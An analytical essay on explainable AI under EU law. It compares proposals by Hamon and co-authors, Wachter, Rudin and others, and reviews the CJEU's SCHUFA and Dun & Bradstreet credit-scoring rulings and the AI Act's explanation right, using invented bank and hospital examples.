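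The suggestion concerns a full risk assessment in which performance is one of several considerations, and a proportionality assessment has to weigh a system's benefits. But the relevant benefit is that of having the network's diagnosis now over having a doctor's diagnosis several hours later, and accuracy on test images doesn't measure that.

### Robustness, security and fairness

The technical part of the proposal concerns robustness, which means roughly that a model keeps working properly when its inputs change or someone tries to make it fail. Hamon and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that a robust and properly tested model will give more trustworthy explanations, even if a human can't read the model directly. It is plausible that this is usually true, but a stable output does not guarantee a stable explanation.

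A made-up function shows why. Suppose a network's estimated probability of infection depended on the brightness x of one patch of the image, on a scale from 0 to 1, as follows:

f(x) = 0.5 + 0.001 sin(1000x)

The output always stays between 0.499 and 0.501, so changing the brightness barely affects the diagnosis. But a simple saliency map relies on the slope, cos(1000x). The slope falls from 1 to −1 when the brightness changes by about 0.003, which reverses the explanation. A controller would therefore have to test the explanations as well as the outputs.

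Stable explanations can also faithfully describe a bad model. A network that relies on the radiographer's marker in the corner of an X-ray might give the same result after any small change to the pixels, and its heat map would reliably highlight the marker. This narrow kind of robustness would not make it a good detector of COVID-19. The hospital would also need to test it on images from other sources and with the markers removed.

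Hamon and colleagues add that, for models that lack explainability, validating performance and improving robustness could provide enough information about the system's logic, "at least for a technical expert or an auditing process". But Articles 13 to 15 give rights to the data subject, who is rarely a technical expert or an auditor. Even to an expert, such tests would mostly show when and how often the network fails.

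They also warn that full technical transparency can help attackers. Someone who has a network's parameters can calculate which tiny changes to an image would alter the network's output, and may also learn how to make an explanation method give misleading results. A simple model's outputs can also reveal its parameters. If the bank in the earlier example told applicants their exact probability of repayment, three applicants with suitably different records could pool their results, work out all three numbers in the formula, and calculate how much extra income to claim falsely.

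This is a good reason for a bank not to publish its model, but a weak one for not telling an applicant that a missed payment counted against her. The official guidance does not generally require disclosure of the full algorithm. Security and transparency therefore conflict most over disclosing parameters and code, which is the kind of disclosure that helps the average data subject least.

Fairness testing is easier to combine with explanation. Many XAI methods can help developers detect bias, so Hamon and colleagues suggest considering the two together. For instance, if an audit finds that the network misses more infections in one group, saliency maps of the missed cases might show developers where to look for the cause. The patient would benefit without having to interpret a map.

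### What trustworthiness-by-design adds

Hamon and colleagues propose complementing explanations with impact assessments, justifications based on broader principles and new technical work on trustworthy AI. They call this combination "trustworthiness-by-design", and developers and controllers would consider all of its parts as a whole.

The GDPR already contains duties of this type. Article 25(1) requires controllers to build in data protection both when they decide how to process data and while they process it, and Article 32(1) requires security appropriate to the risk. Both leave the choice of measures largely to the controller. According to *Regulating AI by Design*, one option is to use an inherently interpretable model, which can make it easier to comply with the duty to disclose information.

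The proposal usefully requires the controller to make these choices together and early. Before building anything, the bank could compare a logistic regression with a more complex model and choose the simpler one if it was nearly as accurate. Once the bank has bought an opaque model and organised its lending around it, it may be able to offer only a post-hoc explanation. The hospital could collect X-rays from several sources and arrange for human review before using the system on patients. In both cases the DPIA would come early enough to change the system, which is also the aim of Article 35.

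The proposal is not very developed as a method. The abstract of the 2022 paper says only that all the approaches would "eventually" need to be considered as a whole. A bank applying the proposal would still have to work out how much testing would make up for a poor explanation, and whether it may judge this for itself. Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022) offered a more practical method, with a software architecture for building explanations in, in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*. They noted that laws do not prescribe how to explain algorithmic decisions, which leaves organisations to devise their own approaches at greater cost. Their aim was narrower, since they dealt only with explanation and not with the other parts of Hamon and co-authors' proposal.

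### Later work

In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and the American law professor Frank Pasquale (2023) took justification further, proposing that developers of high-risk systems should have to justify them to obtain a licence before deployment. This addresses one weakness of the DPIA, in which the controller assesses itself and often shows the result to nobody. It also moves the proposal further from the individual, because a licensing agency would examine the system rather than the decision to refuse an individual applicant.

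In a law dissertation, *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, Loredan (2026) builds on Article 25 by treating explanation as a technical measure that controllers must design into their systems. Loredan cites the 2022 paper as encouragement from the Commission's Joint Research Centre to develop "explainability-by-design". This overstates the paper's official status, since it is a journal article by researchers at the centre and two academics. Loredan also states that a breach of Article 25 can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, but the GDPR puts such breaches in its lower band of fines, with a maximum of €10 million or 2%.

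The dissertation is much more specific than the 2022 paper about what a controller should say. It has one template for a general explanation before a decision and another for an individual explanation afterwards. The second covers the decision, the features that contributed most, a comparison with a more favourable outcome, the person's rights and a contact for questions. Loredan's examples come from online marketing, such as a system that detects visits to the fitness section of a shop and a purchase of running shoes. These inputs have names, like those in a loan application, so the templates don't show what a hospital should write in the box for relevant features when its inputs are pixels.

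Loredan is also stricter about complexity. A controller that claims explanation is technically impossible would conflict with Article 25(1), because it should have considered explanation when it chose the system. This is a strong argument against the bank, but against the hospital it amounts to saying that a deep network should not have been chosen to diagnose patients on its own, which is the ban Hamon and colleagues hoped to avoid.

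Later in the dissertation Loredan is less certain, and asks what should happen if an individual explanation is impossible. In 2019 the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had suggested alternatives for black-box systems: traceability, auditability and openness about what a system can do. Like the DPIA and the justification test, these would provide other safeguards when a decision is unexplained. According to Loredan, no European guideline, opinion or court decision had yet addressed whether these measures would be enough.

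## Rival answers, and what the Court of Justice has required

Hamon and co-authors accept that the explanation of a complex model may be poor, and add other safeguards to compensate. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued in 2017 that a person can get a useful explanation without anyone examining the model's inner workings. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should not depend on opaque models. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) has since decided two credit-scoring cases relevant to all three views.

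### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter and colleagues say an explanation should help a person understand a decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show what she could change to get a better result next time. They argue that none of this requires explaining the model's internal logic. In their definition, a counterfactual changes some variables and keeps the rest the same.

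In the invented credit example, the bank would only need to tell the refused applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of €56,000 or without the missed payment. She could understand this without seeing the formula. If she did miss the payment, she can't change that, but she would know how far her income fell short.

Wachter and colleagues wanted controllers to give counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, even where a human took part. They thought the GDPR offered little support for any of their three aims, so they presented the proposal as going beyond what the law required. They also hoped it would suit controllers, who could explain a decision without disclosing the model.

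That advantage is smaller for simple models. If the applicant knows that the bank adds up weighted values of income and missed payments, she can work out from her two counterfactuals that the bank requires an income of at least €40,000 plus €16,000 for each missed payment. She could then correctly tell a friend with two missed payments to apply only with an income of at least €72,000. Two counterfactuals would reveal much less about a complex model.

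The bank also has to choose which counterfactuals to report. The ideal one changes as little as possible, but income and missed payments have no common unit. Suppose the bank divides each change by the typical spread among its applicants. If incomes typically vary by €20,000 and missed payments by 0.5, a €16,000 change in income counts as 0.8 and a change of one missed payment counts as 2, so the income change is smaller. If missed payments typically vary by 2, the same payment change counts as only 0.5 and becomes the smaller one. Wachter and colleagues prefer to offer several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person can actually change. This works with two variables, but with 300 the bank must leave most of them out.

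For an X-ray, the closest counterfactual would be nearly useless to the patient, because it would describe how the image would have had to differ for the result to be negative, and nobody could see the difference. Suppose, in a model far simpler than a real network, that the log-odds of infection were a weighted sum of the brightness of the image's 50,176 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1 and weights averaging 0.01 in size. Changing every pixel by 0.004, about one shade of grey out of 256, could lower the log-odds by 2 and take the probability of infection from 73% to 27%. Real networks have a similar weakness.

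The hospital could instead use a second network to generate a realistic X-ray that the first would classify as healthy, perhaps with a clearer patch in one lung. A doctor might learn something from comparing the two images. If they differed mainly in the radiographer's marker, the patient could contest the result, but would probably need a doctor to notice the difference. Unlike the loan applicant, the patient wants a correct diagnosis rather than a negative one, so advice on how to get another result does not help.

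Hamon and co-authors tried a counterfactual on the hospital case themselves and did not reject the method. Their doubts about causation and about the best available explanations suggest that they would accept counterfactuals as one of several layers of explanation for the bank, but would doubt that they are enough for the hospital. That reply seems right for the X-ray.

### Using only models that people can understand

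Rudin's main argument is that post-hoc explanations aren't fully faithful to the model. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches it in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person receiving it can't tell whether hers is one of the wrong ones. Rudin therefore prefers to call these explanations approximations, as Ljubiša Metikoš notes in *A Procedural Sedative*. Metikoš also wants simpler, intrinsically interpretable models in high-stakes situations, and cites the legal scholars Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen for the same view.

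One rule Rudin suggested would bar an opaque model only where an interpretable one performs equally well. Her interpretable models also include more than short formulas. For images, she pointed to neural networks that compare parts of a new picture with typical parts of the training pictures. Such a network could show a doctor that a patch of the patient's lung resembles a patch from a confirmed case. The doctor would also see if the network had matched the markers in the corners instead. The hospital might be able to use this kind of network in place of its current one, though what the network treats as similar may not look similar to a doctor.

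Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, would go further and not automate decisions that depend on predicting what people will do, such as whether someone will default on a car loan. The bank would then need a human to decide even if its formula were perfectly clear. The hospital could still automate its diagnosis if it found an interpretable model. Douglas would also let complex models support human decision-makers, for instance by prompting them to consider further factors or showing how they decided similar cases.

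Hamon and co-authors would presumably accept Rudin's rule when an interpretable model does as well as an opaque one, since an impact assessment has to ask whether the processing is necessary. They differ from Rudin when the interpretable model does worse, because they wrote that saving lives might justify a loss of legibility. If an interpretable model missed 18% of infections instead of 15%, it would miss 30 more among 1,000 infected patients. Rudin could answer that doctors would catch more of its errors because they could see what it relied on. Only a trial with doctors, not accuracy on test images, could show which effect is larger.

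### When a credit score is itself a decision

The first of the CJEU's two judgments, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When OQ asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said its clients made the actual decisions.

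The Court held that SCHUFA's calculation of the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22, because it played a "determining role" in the granting of credit. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Under a narrower reading, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score because it would have made no decision, and the bank could not have explained it because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

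The Court also settled an old dispute about Article 22, holding that it lays down a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person concerned never invokes it.

The ruling makes human involvement a less reliable way for controllers of opaque models to avoid the rules on automated decisions. If the hospital's doctors almost always followed the network, a patient could argue that the network's output was already the decision. The argument may not succeed, because the Court was concerned with a gap in legal protection when three separate parties are involved, whereas the network and the doctors belong to the same hospital. But it would help a patient whose doctor merely signs off on the network's results.

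SCHUFA gives some support to the broader set of safeguards that Hamon and co-authors favour. Drawing on recital 71, the Court required national law that authorises automated decisions to provide for appropriate statistical procedures and for measures against errors and discrimination. The controller must also be able to demonstrate compliance with the principles in Article 5, which helps the case for justification. The Court imposed these duties in addition to human intervention and the right to challenge the decision.

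### What the explanation must contain

The second case began when an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it showed her suggested very good credit. An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought CK should get her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check this information.

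In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making mechanism works and of the result it produced. The right's main purpose is to let them express a view on the decision and contest it. The controller must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data.

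The Court's ruling largely ends the argument over whether the right to an explanation exists, and gives the layered scheme that Hamon and co-authors adopted a stronger legal basis. The Court used recital 71, on which they had relied for individual explanations, to interpret a binding article. But it did not make the duty to explain depend on the level of risk, so a controller cannot use the scheme to withhold an individual explanation from someone covered by Article 22.

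The Court held that neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. This fits Hamon and co-authors' warning about the transparency fallacy. The bank would probably have to put even its short formula into plain words.

The Court was more favourable to counterfactuals. For profiling of the kind in CK's case, it said the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The bank's statement about €56,000 and the missed payment is close to this. But the Court did not say that counterfactuals are always enough or that controllers must use them.

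### Whether complexity can excuse a poor explanation

The Court held that complexity cannot relieve the controller of its duty to explain. A hospital therefore can't say that its network is too complicated and offer an impact assessment instead. The ruling weakens Hamon and co-authors' suggestion that Articles 13 to 15 leave room for a controller whose best explanation is unsatisfactory. It does not contradict them outright, because they wanted to add safeguards rather than drop explanation.

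It is less clear how good the explanation must be. Dun & Bradstreet used a formula whose factors an outside expert could list, so it could have disclosed more than it did. The hospital may have nothing better to disclose. It could cite the Court's statement that people must be able to understand which of their data the controller used, and answer that it used the chest X-ray.

That answer would probably fail. The Court reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it, and a patient who learns only that the network processed the X-ray has not been given those reasons. If the hospital could not give them, it would have to change the model or let a doctor decide. Hamon and co-authors feared this strict reading. The judgment makes it more likely, but does not contradict their view that some models can't satisfy it.

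### Trade secrets and the problem of checking

A controller that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Member states can't decide the matter in advance, so the Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access when it would reveal a business secret. A bank afraid that applicants will exploit its formula could presumably use the same procedure, but not refuse to explain anything at all.

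Metikoš calls the result a "procedural sedative", arguing that controllers produce and select the explanations themselves and that people have a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. This goes too far as a statement of the law, because a controller must explain the procedure it "actually applied", and an account of a different procedure would not meet that requirement. The Court also said Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any discrepancy between the score it showed CK and the real one. The Court did not forbid controllers from disclosing a formula, but they cannot rely on the formula alone.

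The practical criticism is stronger. The Viennese court had asked whether people must receive enough information to check that an explanation is true, but the Court of Justice did not require this. Metikoš also warns that overburdened authorities will slow the trade-secret procedure. CK's case gives reason for concern, since she won a final judgment in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it in February 2025.

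### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not solely automated. A person can obtain from the deployer, the organisation using the system, "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

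Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the right, so it matters most when a human makes the final decision. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. If a loan officer considered such a system's score and refused an applicant, the applicant could therefore ask the bank for an explanation, even if the score was not decisive enough for Article 22.

It is less certain that Article 86 applies to the hospital's network. AI in medical devices usually counts as high-risk under the Act's product-safety rules in Annex I, which Article 86 does not cover. But it does cover Annex III, which lists systems for emergency patient triage, and a network that determines who goes to intermediate care might qualify. If it doesn't, the patient has to rely on the GDPR.

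In 2026 the EU postponed much of the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation's preamble on EUR-Lex attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The rules for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems covered by Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for those covered by Annex I.

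The amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not postpone Article 86, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the text does postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that it has no such system to explain until December 2027. Systems already on the market by then remain outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that keeps its present scoring model may therefore owe no explanation under Article 86 for years.

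### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. Its draft would restate Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. A controller could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. This would help the bank more than the hospital, which would still need explicit consent or a special law to use health data. The draft would keep the safeguards in Article 22(3).

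Another part of the draft would make it easier for controllers to refuse access requests they consider abusive, including those made for purposes other than data protection. That could matter more for explanations, because people now obtain them through the right of access. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports that a European Trade Union Institute study found the proposals would weaken workers' data rights. The article also notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their data rights.

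These changes are not law as of December 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position in October. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Articles 15 and 22 therefore still apply as the Court interpreted them.

### Where the positions part

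Hamon and co-authors treat the lack of causal links as a limit on explanation, whereas Wachter and colleagues say a counterfactual needs no knowledge of causes in the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief, even if the belief is silly. A bank that lent by star sign could also give an accurate counterfactual. The Court's requirement concerns the procedure the controller actually used, so the controller need not prove that a missed payment causes default. Whether the bank may rely on that correlation is a separate question of fairness and accuracy, which a justification answers better than an explanation does.

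They also differ on who explanations are for. Wachter and colleagues focus on the person who wants to act on a decision, and the Court largely does too. Rudin is at least as concerned with the experts who have to find a model's mistakes, and Metikoš wants access for outside critics. Hamon and co-authors would give different explanations to different audiences, which seems the most realistic approach, since an auditor would learn very little from the applicant's two sentences about income and missed payments. The Court's judgment secures only the applicant's explanation, so auditors have to depend on the authorities' powers and on what the controller chooses to publish.

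The sharpest disagreement is over whether other safeguards can replace an explanation. Rudin and Metikoš think a controller that cannot explain a high-stakes decision faithfully should generally use a different model. Hamon and co-authors would let it keep the model if an impact assessment, a justification and technical testing compensated for the lack of a faithful explanation. The Court has required such safeguards in addition to an explanation and has not accepted them as a substitute. Neither of its cases involved images, but unless a later ruling makes an exception, a hospital that cannot give its patients reasons would be unwise to rely on its impact assessment.
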